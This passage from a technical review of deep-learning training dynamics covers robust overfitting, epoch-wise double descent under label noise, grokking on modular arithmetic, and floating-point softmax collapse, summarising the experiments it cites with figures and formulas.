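Experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest that collapse does not fully determine test accuracy. They fixed the last layer in a simplex arrangement before training and trained the network ten times, assigning the classes to different corners each time. They did the same with ten rotations of the whole arrangement. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all the networks reached 100% training accuracy and a loss near zero, but their test accuracies differed noticeably. Gao and colleagues suggested that some arrangements suit the data better, for example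 by putting cats closer to dogs than to trucks when the symmetry isn't perfect. They used the same random seed throughout, but changing the last layer alters the course of training anyway, so part of the spread could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Epochs, updates and the learning rate

The learning-rate cuts are another possible source of the late gains. To separate their effect from that of longer training, it helps to distinguish epochs from updates. A network updates its weights once per batch of training examples, so

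updates = epochs × training examples / batch size

One epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes about 391 updates with batches of 128 images, but only about 12 with batches of 4,096.

Large batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but researchers had found that networks trained with them did worse on new examples, even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) traced the problem to the number of updates. Over the same number of epochs, a network trained on batches of 4,096 gets 1/32 as many updates as one trained on batches of 128.

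The table gives validation accuracy in percent. The adjusted runs used a higher learning rate and modified batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch. Hoffer and colleagues took these averages over groups of 128 examples even when the batch was larger.

| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch, same epochs | Large batch, adjusted | Adjusted, same number of updates |
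|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

The adjustments closed much of the gap, and matching the number of updates closed the rest. In the last column, the first three networks trained for 32 times as many epochs as in the small-batch runs and were slightly more accurate. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of training length unless the batch size is also known.

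Hoffer and colleagues also questioned when to cut the learning rate. Practitioners usually cut it when validation error levels off, for fear that the network will overfit if training error keeps falling. Hoffer and colleagues kept the rate high for longer. Validation error barely moved during the extra epochs, but it dropped sharply after the cut, and the final network was substantially more accurate. The benefit of the extra epochs appeared only after the cut. In the results of Papyan and colleagues, the epochs before a cut might likewise have contributed to a gain after it.

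Hoffer and colleagues explained this by comparing the weights to a particle wandering over a rugged landscape. The particle's distance from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, which matched their measurements, so it takes a very long time to reach distant, wide valleys. They assumed that networks in wide valleys generalize better. The accuracies in the table don't depend on this explanation.

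### Sixteen epochs of reasoning fine-tuning

More recently, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of epochs and the learning rate separately in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, though with language models instead of image classifiers. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on worked examples. The main dataset had about 20,000 mathematics problems with long step-by-step solutions, and the main model had 14 billion weights. They tested it on mathematics, as well as on coding, science and following instructions, which the training data didn't cover.

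They compared four schedules:

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Rate during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00005 | decays | good on most tests |
| 16 | 0.00005 | decays | stable or still improving on most tests |
| 16 | 0.00005 | constant | late losses on some tests outside mathematics |
| 16 | 0.0001 | constant | broad losses, including in mathematics |

Doubling the epochs did little harm when the learning rate decayed. Keeping the rate constant brought some late losses, and doubling the constant rate made them much worse. So 16 epochs can be harmless or clearly harmful on the same data, depending on the learning rate. The reason decay protects the model is less clear. A decaying rate of this kind averages about half its peak, so the constant-rate run had larger steps at the end and about twice the total step length. Either difference could have caused the losses.

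Stopping early was also risky. The model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one epoch, but reached 68.9% after eight. Ren and colleagues found similar dips and recoveries on several other tests and in other sufficiently capable models. They argue that some earlier studies reporting that fine-tuning fails to generalize had stopped training during the dip.

They also compared repeated passes with a single pass, using 640 updates and batches of 32 in both cases. After eight passes through about 2,500 examples, the model scored 61.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 59.9% on graduate-level science questions. After one pass through 20,000 examples, it scored 48.0% and 46.8%. The model seems to need several exposures to learn from such long solutions. More data still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. Eight passes through all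 20,000 examples, with batches of 256 to keep the number of updates at 640, raised the scores to 66.0% and 63.3%.

Fine-tuning on the long solutions improved test scores, but it also made the three models tested for safety more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was much larger than with fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final short solutions.

### Robust overfitting

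The clearest late harm without added label errors occurs in networks trained to resist attacks. An attacker can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. In adversarial training, the defender makes such alterations during training and teaches the network to give the right label anyway. Each update has two stages. The training program first searches for the small alteration δ that raises the loss most on each image, and then adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the altered images:

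minimise over w the sum of [ maximum over small δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies under attack. The attack altered each image in several small steps that each raised the loss. It could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 on the three smaller datasets in this table, and by at most 4 on ImageNet. All figures are test errors in percent, and ordinary error is the error on unaltered images.

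| Dataset | Lowest robust error | Final robust error | Ordinary error at the epoch with the lowest robust error | Final ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Robust test error rose by 6.6 to 22.8 points from its lowest value, while robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly over the same epochs, so choosing a network by ordinary accuracy alone would have meant keeping the less robust one. The ImageNet figures come from further training of networks released by other researchers, and final errors there varied widely from epoch to epoch. When the attack was instead limited by the total squared change to the image, the rise ranged from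 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

Using test error to choose when to stop makes early stopping look better than it is, but only slightly here. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch where that error was lowest.

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between methods. A well-known method called TRADES depended on early stopping for its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which had looked like a clear advance over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack.

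Papyan and colleagues reported that robustness improved during the terminal phase in networks trained on unaltered images. They measured the smallest alteration that changed the answer for each of 100 test images per network, and in most cases it grew. This is compatible with the results above, because an ordinary network can become somewhat harder to fool with more training, even though one trained against attacks loses part of a much stronger resistance.

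### What might cause robust overfitting

On CIFAR-10, robust test error dropped briefly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then climbed until training ended at epoch 200. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, but robust overfitting still occurred with each, and the lowest robust error was higher than with the original schedule. On SVHN, where the learning rate started ten times lower, robust error began to rise before any cut. Robust overfitting therefore seems to begin once the learning rate is low enough, whether or not it has just changed.

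Learning-rate decay thus coincided with harm late in training here, although it protected the language models in the fine-tuning experiment. The reason may be that small steps let a network fit its training set more closely, which does harm only if a close fit is harmful. A schedule can also end training while the error is still low. With a one-step attack that needs less compute during training, a 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell to zero finished with a robust error of 53.2%. A 200-epoch run with the usual learning-rate cuts reached 53.7% partway through but finished at 59.8%.

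Rice and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Networks that are too large. Wider networks had lower robust error at the end of training as well as at their best epoch, apart from a temporary rise at intermediate widths. This is the double descent seen in ordinary training. Every width still showed a large gap between the best and final errors, so double descent doesn't explain the late harm.
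- An attack that is too weak. Networks trained against one-step attacks sometimes learn to resist only those, and a stronger attack on the training images exposes the failure. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack as in training and appears only on test images.
- Too little regularisation. Two kinds of penalty on large weights left final robust errors of 53.0% and 55.2%. Masking out a random patch of each image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. None of these beat the 46.9% from early stopping alone.

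The most promising possible explanation is a shortage of data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, severe robust overfitting disappeared. Robust error varied widely between epochs and averaged 47.1% at the end, but its lowest value, 40.2%, was the only clear improvement on early stopping.

Memorisation may be the link between too little data and the harm that appears late in training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* cites a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that a network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set and do much worse on test data. To fit a training image robustly, the network must give the same label to every slightly altered version of it. An ordinary network can fit an odd photograph by changing its answers in a tiny region, but a robust one has to change them over a larger region, which may push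 the boundary closer to other images. This would be consistent with the results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the final networks classified unaltered test images slightly better, but an attacker could cause more of those images to be misclassified by altering them slightly. The explanation remains a conjecture because Rice and colleagues didn't measure how far the boundary moved or which training images moved it.

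## Long training when some labels are wrong

Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy peaks and then falls while a network fits random labels. Training for much longer can reverse the fall. When test error falls, rises and then falls again during training, the pattern is called epoch-wise double descent.

### Three courses of test error

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues first described this pattern in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet18s, image networks with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the training images mislabeled. Each mislabeled image got a random label from the nine wrong classes and kept it throughout training. The networks trained for 4,000 epochs at a small constant learning rate, with random cropping and flipping but no penalty on large weights. The networks differed in width, the number of filters in each layer. A standard ResNet18 has 64 filters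 in each of its first layers.

With 20% wrong labels, the test error (measured against correct labels) took one of three courses:

- In small networks, which never came close to fitting the training set, it fell throughout.
- In medium ones, which only just reached near-zero training error by the end, it followed the classical U shape.
- In large ones, it fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again.

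The third pattern also appeared with 10% wrong labels, on CIFAR-100, and in a five-layer convolutional network. Other training methods and learning-rate schedules didn't remove it. When they added no label errors, Nakkiran and colleagues found no such peak over the epochs in any network they checked, including language models trained to translate.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar dependence on size in convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Networks wide enough to interpolate went through epoch-wise double descent. Narrower ones didn't recover within the 4,000 epochs.

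### Effective model complexity

Double descent also occurs as networks get wider, with the length of training held fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that width and training time both act through one quantity, the effective model complexity (EMC). This is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

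The average is over random training sets from the same source, and ε is a small number.

The number of epochs is part of the training procedure, so training a network for 10 epochs and training it for 1,000 count as two procedures. Suppose 10 epochs are enough to fit 5,000 images almost perfectly but not 50,000, and 1,000 epochs are enough for both. The EMC is then below 50,000 for the short procedure and at least 50,000 for the long one. Extra epochs raise the EMC because they give the network time to fit more examples, while wrong labels lower it because they take longer to fit.

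Under the hypothesis, the effect of raising the EMC depends on how it compares with n, the number of training examples. If the EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower the test error. If the two are about equal, raising the EMC may either lower or raise the test error. On this account, a small network's EMC stays well below n during training, a medium one's ends up near n, and a large one's passes n and keeps rising.

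Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why the middle range is dangerous. If a network can only just fit its training set, there is almost only one way to do so, and fitting wrong labels spoils its other predictions. A network with spare capacity can fit the same labels in many ways, and training seems to find one that does less damage. This explanation is more convincing for width than for epochs. A wide network has the same number of weights at epoch 100 as at epoch 4,000, so longer training gives it more time to reach other solutions but doesn't add capacity.

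Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose ε and use 0.1, which is a loose standard for a perfect fit. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a network with 10% training error has fitted at least half of the wrong ones. They also don't define "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and they say the width of the dangerous interval depends on the data and the procedure in ways they don't yet understand. So nobody can calculate in advance when the error will start to rise or whether it will recover. A rise at an unexpected time doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the interval might be wide.

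### Two U-shaped curves added together

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) gives a different explanation. A network learns some parts of a problem faster than others, and each part has its own U-shaped error curve. If the curves reach their minimums at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

They work this out for linear regression with independent input features and many more examples than features. The error on new data is then approximately a constant plus one term for each feature:

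U(t) = A(1 − s)^(2t) + v(1 − (1 − s)^t)²

Here t is the number of training steps, and A is the error that comes from ignoring the feature. The noise term v is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of training examples. The speed s is the step size times the feature's variance, so the model learns a feature faster when it varies more. The first part of the formula is the error from the part of the pattern the model hasn't learned yet, which shrinks to zero. The second is the error from the noise it has fitted so far, which grows to v.

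Take an invented case with two features, each with A = 1, and speeds of 0.1 and 0.001. The total error starts at 2.00 and then depends on the noise (the constant is left out):

| Noise term v | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 (step 11) | 1.41 (step 38) | 0.83 (step 1,098) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 (step 5) | 2.39 (step 50) | 2.10 (step 511) | 3.00 |

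In the middle row, the fast feature is nearly learned by step 11 and then starts to fit noise, which raises the total error. By step 38 it has little noise left to fit, and the slow feature's steady improvement brings the total back down. The error doesn't fall below its first minimum until about step 107, so a stopping rule that waited 50 steps for an improvement would have missed the better solution. In the top row, the noise does so little harm that the slow feature's improvement always outweighs it. In the bottom row, the error after step 5 never gets as low as the first minimum.

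This small model has two noise thresholds. A peak appears once v exceeds about 0.2, and the first minimum becomes the lower of the two once v reaches about 1.

One remedy in this model is to give the slow feature a step size 100 times larger, so that both features learn at the same speed and their minimums coincide. With v = 0.5, the error then falls to 0.67 at about step 10, lower than either minimum in the table. It still climbs to 1.00 afterwards, so early stopping is more valuable with this remedy than without it.

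Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same idea on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned much faster than the others. Using a smaller step size for that layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In a ResNet-18, using smaller steps for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent.

These experiments show that a network can fit wrong labels without going through the peak. They are weaker evidence that each layer has its own U-shaped curve, because changing the step size for half a network also changes the rest of training. The supporting theorem for two-layer networks gives only an upper bound on the error. It also requires the width to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of training examples, though Heckel and Yilmaz say this exponent can be lowered.

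There is more direct evidence that the second descent involves learning something new. According to *Forget Me Not*, many test images that a network got right before the dip in accuracy and then forgot were never relearned. Most of the late gain came from images it had previously got wrong. Over the same epochs, most of the training examples it was newly fitting had correct labels. The network thus seems to learn hard but genuine patterns at the same time as it fits the noise. (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, instead trace one case to a non-standard training recipe that harmed both the network's internal representation and the final layer that reads it.)

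### How much noise it takes

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked for such thresholds in real networks. They trained ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 10% wrong labels, ten times for each setting. They left out CIFAR-100 because it already has so many wrong or ambiguous labels that very small amounts of noise would be impossible to study.

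With no added label noise, test error fell throughout training at every width. The two narrower widths showed little or no double descent at any noise level. At the standard width of 64, a small peak in test error began to emerge when 2.5% of the labels were wrong (1,250 of the 50,000 training images), but it was no larger than the curve's ordinary fluctuations. Above 2.5%, the peak was clear.

The benefit of training through the second descent depended on how many labels were wrong. At the standard width, test error was lowest at the end of training when 2.5% to 5% of the labels were wrong. In a network of width 92, this range extended to 7.5%. When 10% of the labels were wrong, test error was lower at the first minimum at both widths, so stopping early gave the better network.

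These percentages vary between experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, but in their runs test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum. They used Adam, whereas Stephenson and Lee used plain stochastic gradient descent, which may account for the difference.

Stephenson and Lee explain the thresholds with a linear model similar to the one above, in which noise affects only the features that training learns quickly. In one of two tests of this idea, they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 largest principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. These components hold 90% of the variance. The double descent disappeared, but accuracy fell because the lost detail was useful.

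In the second test, Stephenson and Lee replaced the last layer's weights at various points in training, without changing the images. They calculated the new weights from an approximate formula for what endless training of that layer would produce. This removed the double descent at every level of label noise up to 40%. Test error was lower than with standard training when there was noise, and about the same when there was none.

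Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak by slowing the last layer's training, and Stephenson and Lee removed it by skipping to the end of that layer's training. Both results suggest that the timing of the last layer's training matters, but together they don't support the simple explanation that the layer learns too fast.

Stephenson and Lee regard their second test as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, since the procedure eventually fits the whole training set without a peak in test error. They add that the hypothesis predicts double descent at all noise levels. This seems too strong. Under the hypothesis, test error may rise when the EMC is close to n, but it doesn't have to, so a missing peak doesn't contradict the hypothesis. The results do show that knowing the EMC isn't enough to predict whether a peak will occur.

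### Fitting the wrong labels doesn't guarantee recovery

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) found in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* that the capacity to fit the whole training set isn't enough to make a network eventually improve again after it fits its wrong labels. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

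The largest network learned only correctly labelled images for about 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels about as well, but neither had a second descent in test loss. Test loss rose in the smallest network and did not clearly rise in the middle one. A network can therefore fit wrong labels well with or without benign overfitting.

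Kubo and colleagues say that their three networks match the three courses Nakkiran and colleagues described, but the match is loose. In the 2019 experiments, the small networks couldn't fit the training set and kept improving, while Kubo and colleagues' smallest network fitted its training set and got worse.

They also compared the average internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In later layers, these averages moved further apart during training, which could let a network give some frog images the wrong label without changing its answer for others. The separation was about as strong in the middle network as in the largest, but only the largest had a second descent. Separation may therefore help, but something else must also differ between the two networks.

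Seven thousand epochs with batches of 512 images is nearly 700,000 updates. The learning rate was ten times lower than in the 2019 ResNet experiments. The recovery might have come sooner with a higher rate, so the number of epochs does not show how long another network would need.

### Deep networks that hardly get worse

In some networks, wrong labels do too little harm late in training to matter. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,600 correctly labelled photographs. They added 1,400 photographs of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random, and tested the networks only on new photographs of cats and dogs. They varied the networks' design and number of weights, from about one weight per training image to about 100.

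A two-layer convolutional network and a network whose early layers stayed at their random starting weights both got worse as they fitted the automobile labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every automobile label, and their test error then barely changed up to epoch 1,500.

The noise in this design looks easy to absorb, because the test set has no automobiles and a network can get every automobile wrong without lowering its test score. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore also put the random labels on cats and dogs, and the larger networks still did best after fitting all the random labels. A random choice between two classes is right half the time, so 20% random labels means only about 10% wrong ones. The result also held with a standard recipe of cross-entropy loss, cropped and flipped images, and a decaying learning rate.

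They propose that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Stephenson and Lee's results, in which ResNet18s trained with 10% wrong labels did better at the first minimum than after longer training. One task had two classes and the other had ten, and the training sets differed in size, but no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

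Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that both outcomes are possible in a simpler setting, a kernel method, which predicts from fixed measures of similarity between examples. Their kernels have a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule shared by the correct labels, and a remaining part of strength μ⋆, which provides the capacity to fit random ones. With a share r of labels random, stopping early helps exactly when

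μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − r)²) − 1)

The right-hand side is 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.55 with 40%. A kernel with a ratio of 0.7 should therefore train to the end with 20% random labels but stop early with 40%. The size of the training set doesn't change the share of random labels at which early stopping starts to help, but it does change how much early stopping helps. In one worked case, this boundary was at 26% random labels, and early stopping above it gained only a few tenths of a percentage point.

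The kernel on the boundary, when trained to the end, has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. The theorem rules out the general claim that fitting random labels must eventually raise the test error. It doesn't explain the networks, because their internal features change during training while the kernel's stay fixed.

### A recommender that didn't recover

One attempt to use epoch-wise double descent in practice failed. In *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders*, Sharma, Parekh and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the software company Intuit that suggests products to customer-support agents during calls. Their early network overfitted quickly, and they wondered whether they were seeing only the first half of a double descent. To find out, they trained a network with 37 million weights for 200 epochs with 15% label noise, no regularisation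 and no early stopping.

They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks matching products above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of matches in the data, here roughly 0.04. The validation score peaked at 0.743 at epoch 16, then fell steadily to 0.290 at epoch 199, with no second rise.

This training set had about 900,000 rows, 18 times as many as CIFAR-10. With equal batch sizes, 200 epochs on it would take as many updates as 3,600 epochs on CIFAR-10, so training for 200 epochs rather than 4,000 does not obviously explain the result.

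The noise may have been a bigger obstacle. Only about 4% of the training rows were matches. If the 15% of wrong labels were spread evenly over all rows, about 14% of the rows would be non-matches labelled as matches, and only about 3.5% would be matches labelled correctly. Four out of five "match" labels would then be wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, about 85% of the images labelled "dog" really are dogs. A noise percentage from a balanced dataset can be misleading when one class is rare.

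It was also a single run at one size, and Sharma and colleagues don't say whether the network had fitted all its training labels. A later recovery is possible, but the run showed no sign of one.

### What to do when the test curve rises

When some labels are wrong, a rising test error usually means that fitting the wrong labels currently does more harm than learning the remaining useful patterns does good. It doesn't show whether the error will later fall again. In the 2019 experiments, test error fell and then rose for both medium and large networks, but only the large ones recovered. Reaching zero training error doesn't guarantee a recovery either, since Kubo and colleagues' smaller networks fitted their wrong labels and their test error stayed the same or got worse.

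The amount of label noise and the size of the network predict a second descent better than the shape of the curve so far does. A second descent below the first minimum is most plausible when a few percent of the labels are wrong and the network can fit the training set easily. When 10% or more are wrong, the first minimum is often the lower one, though the deep cat-and-dog classifiers are an exception. If almost all the labels are correct, double descent probably doesn't explain the rise, and another cause, such as adversarial training, is more likely.

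Someone who can train for more epochs doesn't have to predict whether validation error will recover. If they keep the network with the lowest validation error, a failed recovery wastes only computing time, as with Prechelt's slower stopping rules. A rule that stops after a few epochs without improvement will miss almost any second descent.

The validation labels may be wrong too, which makes a rise look smaller than it is. Suppose that a share p of the labels in a ten-class validation set are wrong, with each wrong class equally likely. A classifier with a true error of e then has an average measured error of

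p + (1 − 10p/9)e

When 20% of the validation labels are wrong, a rise in true error from 15% to 20% is measured as a rise from 31.7% to 35.6%. The best epoch stays the same on average, but finding it reliably takes a larger validation set because the measured difference is about four points instead of five.

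## Very long training: late gains and later losses

Test accuracy can also rise long after interpolation when every label is correct. The clearest cases come from small artificial tasks. A network fits its training set, does no better than guessing on new examples for thousands of epochs, and then learns to classify nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Learning division from half a table

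*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The paper's best-known task is division modulo 97, in which 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of them and tested it on the rest. The network had to choose one of 97 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

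The network was a small transformer, the design used in language models, with about 400,000 weights. It fitted the training set in fewer than 1,000 updates. Validation accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 updates and approached 100% only after nearly a million. With batches of 512, Power and colleagues' usual size, a million updates is about 100,000 epochs. Validation loss rose between about update 100 and update 100,000 and then fell, so almost any early-stopping rule would have ended the run before the network learned to divide.

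Longer training doesn't always lead to generalization. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized within 100,000 updates, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

### What determines the delay

The delay depends heavily on the size of the training set. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations (reorderings) of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The networks still fit the training set in 1,000 to 10,000 updates. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more nearly together. Grokking is therefore typical of training sets that are barely large enough for the network to find the rule.

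The encoding of the inputs also affects how far test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) gave each number in an addition task a random code of 14 binary digits instead of a separate input. This made the examples harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together. The delay seems to come from how easily a network can memorise the examples rather than from anything special about modular arithmetic.

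Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, makes grokking much more likely. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. But grokking also occurred without it in their million-update run.

Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay through the growth of the weights after interpolation. At that stage the updates mostly inflate the scores, while weight decay shrinks the weights. At first, larger scores reduce the training loss by more than they increase the penalty. When the two effects balance, only changes that do more than rescale the scores can lower the total loss, and the network begins to find the rule. This would explain why generalization comes late even with weight decay.

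The size of the initial weights also matters. *Omnigrok* (2022) argues that a network with large weights has many solutions that fit the training set but do badly on new examples, and that training reaches these solutions quickly and leaves them slowly. The paper produced grokking on MNIST, film reviews and molecular data, but in a slightly non-standard setup and less dramatically than in arithmetic. Shrinking weights can't be the whole explanation, because Prieto and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay while the total size of the weights grew substantially.

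### When rounding removes part of the gradient

Without weight decay, scores can eventually grow large enough for rounding errors to disrupt training. Take a three-class example with scores of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. To avoid very large numbers, standard software subtracts the highest score from all three, which gives 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are 1, 0.000000015 and 0.000000015, and softmax divides each by their sum, 1.00000003. In float32, the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1.

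The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient for the correct score, meaning the slope of the loss as that score changes. The true gradient is −0.00000003, but the computer calculates it by subtracting one from the rounded probability, which is one. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients for the two wrong scores remain nonzero because floating-point formats represent numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one.

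Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where the failure begins in three formats. They measure the correct score's lead over all the wrong scores combined, defined as the correct score minus the logarithm of the sum of the wrong scores' exponentials. In the example above, the lead is about 17.3, just past the float32 threshold. The middle column follows from their thresholds.

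| Number format | Total probability of wrong classes | Lead of the correct score over all wrong scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | below 0.004 | above 5.5 |
| float32 | below 0.00000006 | above 16.6 |
| float64 | below 0.0000000000000001 | above 36.7 |

Soudry and colleagues' 4,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run ended with a mean training loss of 0.00003, about 500 times the float32 threshold. Many examples may still have had losses below it, because a few hard examples can account for most of the mean.

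Prieto and colleagues showed that the collapse can stop a network from generalizing. They trained a small network without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, and its test accuracy stayed at chance. With more training data, test accuracy rose until the collapse set in, which happened later in float64 than in float32. When they deliberately set the correct-class gradients to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way, so the collapse probably caused the stall.

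They proposed two remedies besides higher precision. StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The scores 9, −9 and −9 then become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.98, far from the rounding limit. With StableMax, the same kind of network generalized without weight decay. The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights w:

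g − (w·g / w·w) w

This prevents the updates from simply scaling up the weights. Networks trained this way generalized without the usual delay, which supports the view that inflating the scores causes both the delay and the eventual failure.

Stalled training can also produce sudden spikes in the loss. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links these spikes to the surviving wrong-class gradients. The gradients for all the scores normally add up to zero. After the collapse they don't, and the last layer's average weights and the average features start making each other grow. Eventually some examples fall back below the threshold and their correct-class gradients reappear. The training method Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average is tiny by then, so the network takes a huge step and the loss shoots up. Computing the loss alone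 in float64 removed the spikes.

In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy. Power and colleagues' million-update run used the same task and, like those runs, Adam without weight decay, so rounding may have contributed to its late success. In other setups, spikes lower test accuracy. When Barron and colleagues trained a network on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy reached 61% before a spike cut it to 23%. With their corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

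Their correction calculates the correct-class gradient as minus the sum of the others, so it never adds a tiny number to 1. They compared it with earlier remedies on addition modulo 31, with weight decay and Adam's usual settings:

| Loss calculation | Test accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% ± 5.4 |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% ± 4.7 |
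| Liu and colleagues' gradient adjustment, float32 | 97.9% ± 3.2 |
| Barron and colleagues' correction, float32 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |

Each row has only three to five runs, so the differences between the middle rows mean little. The correction did as well as float64 without the extra precision.

### The features improve before the jump

A network may learn a rule gradually even if its test accuracy jumps suddenly. Chou and colleagues looked for earlier progress by tracking a network's features separately from its final layer. They studied modular addition, permutations and a task in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs.

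Their main measure, the critical dimension, is roughly the number of random directions one must keep for a linear boundary to still separate the features of different classes half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate. Across the tasks and network designs, 5–50% of the measure's total fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to jump, as did 20–80% of its total fall on training examples.

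Meanwhile, the final layer was fitting the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured how well the features would guide that layer's updates toward the correct labels. On this measure, the advantage of training examples over test examples was usually largest between interpolation and the jump in test accuracy, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

These results are evidence against a strict version of an earlier theory, in which the features hardly change until the jump. But that theory is still a fair approximation where only 5% of the improvement on test examples came early. The experiments measured the features and the final layer over time without changing either one separately, so they don't prove that slowly changing features cause the delay.

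Chou and colleagues then examined the MNIST case from *Omnigrok* and concluded that its late gain was an artefact of the training recipe, which multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. To judge the features separately, they trained a new final layer on them with strong weight decay. Before the late rise in test accuracy, this new layer did worse and worse, and the critical dimension rose. So the features were deteriorating, whereas in the arithmetic tasks they improved. With standard initial weights and more data, both the delay and the deterioration disappeared.

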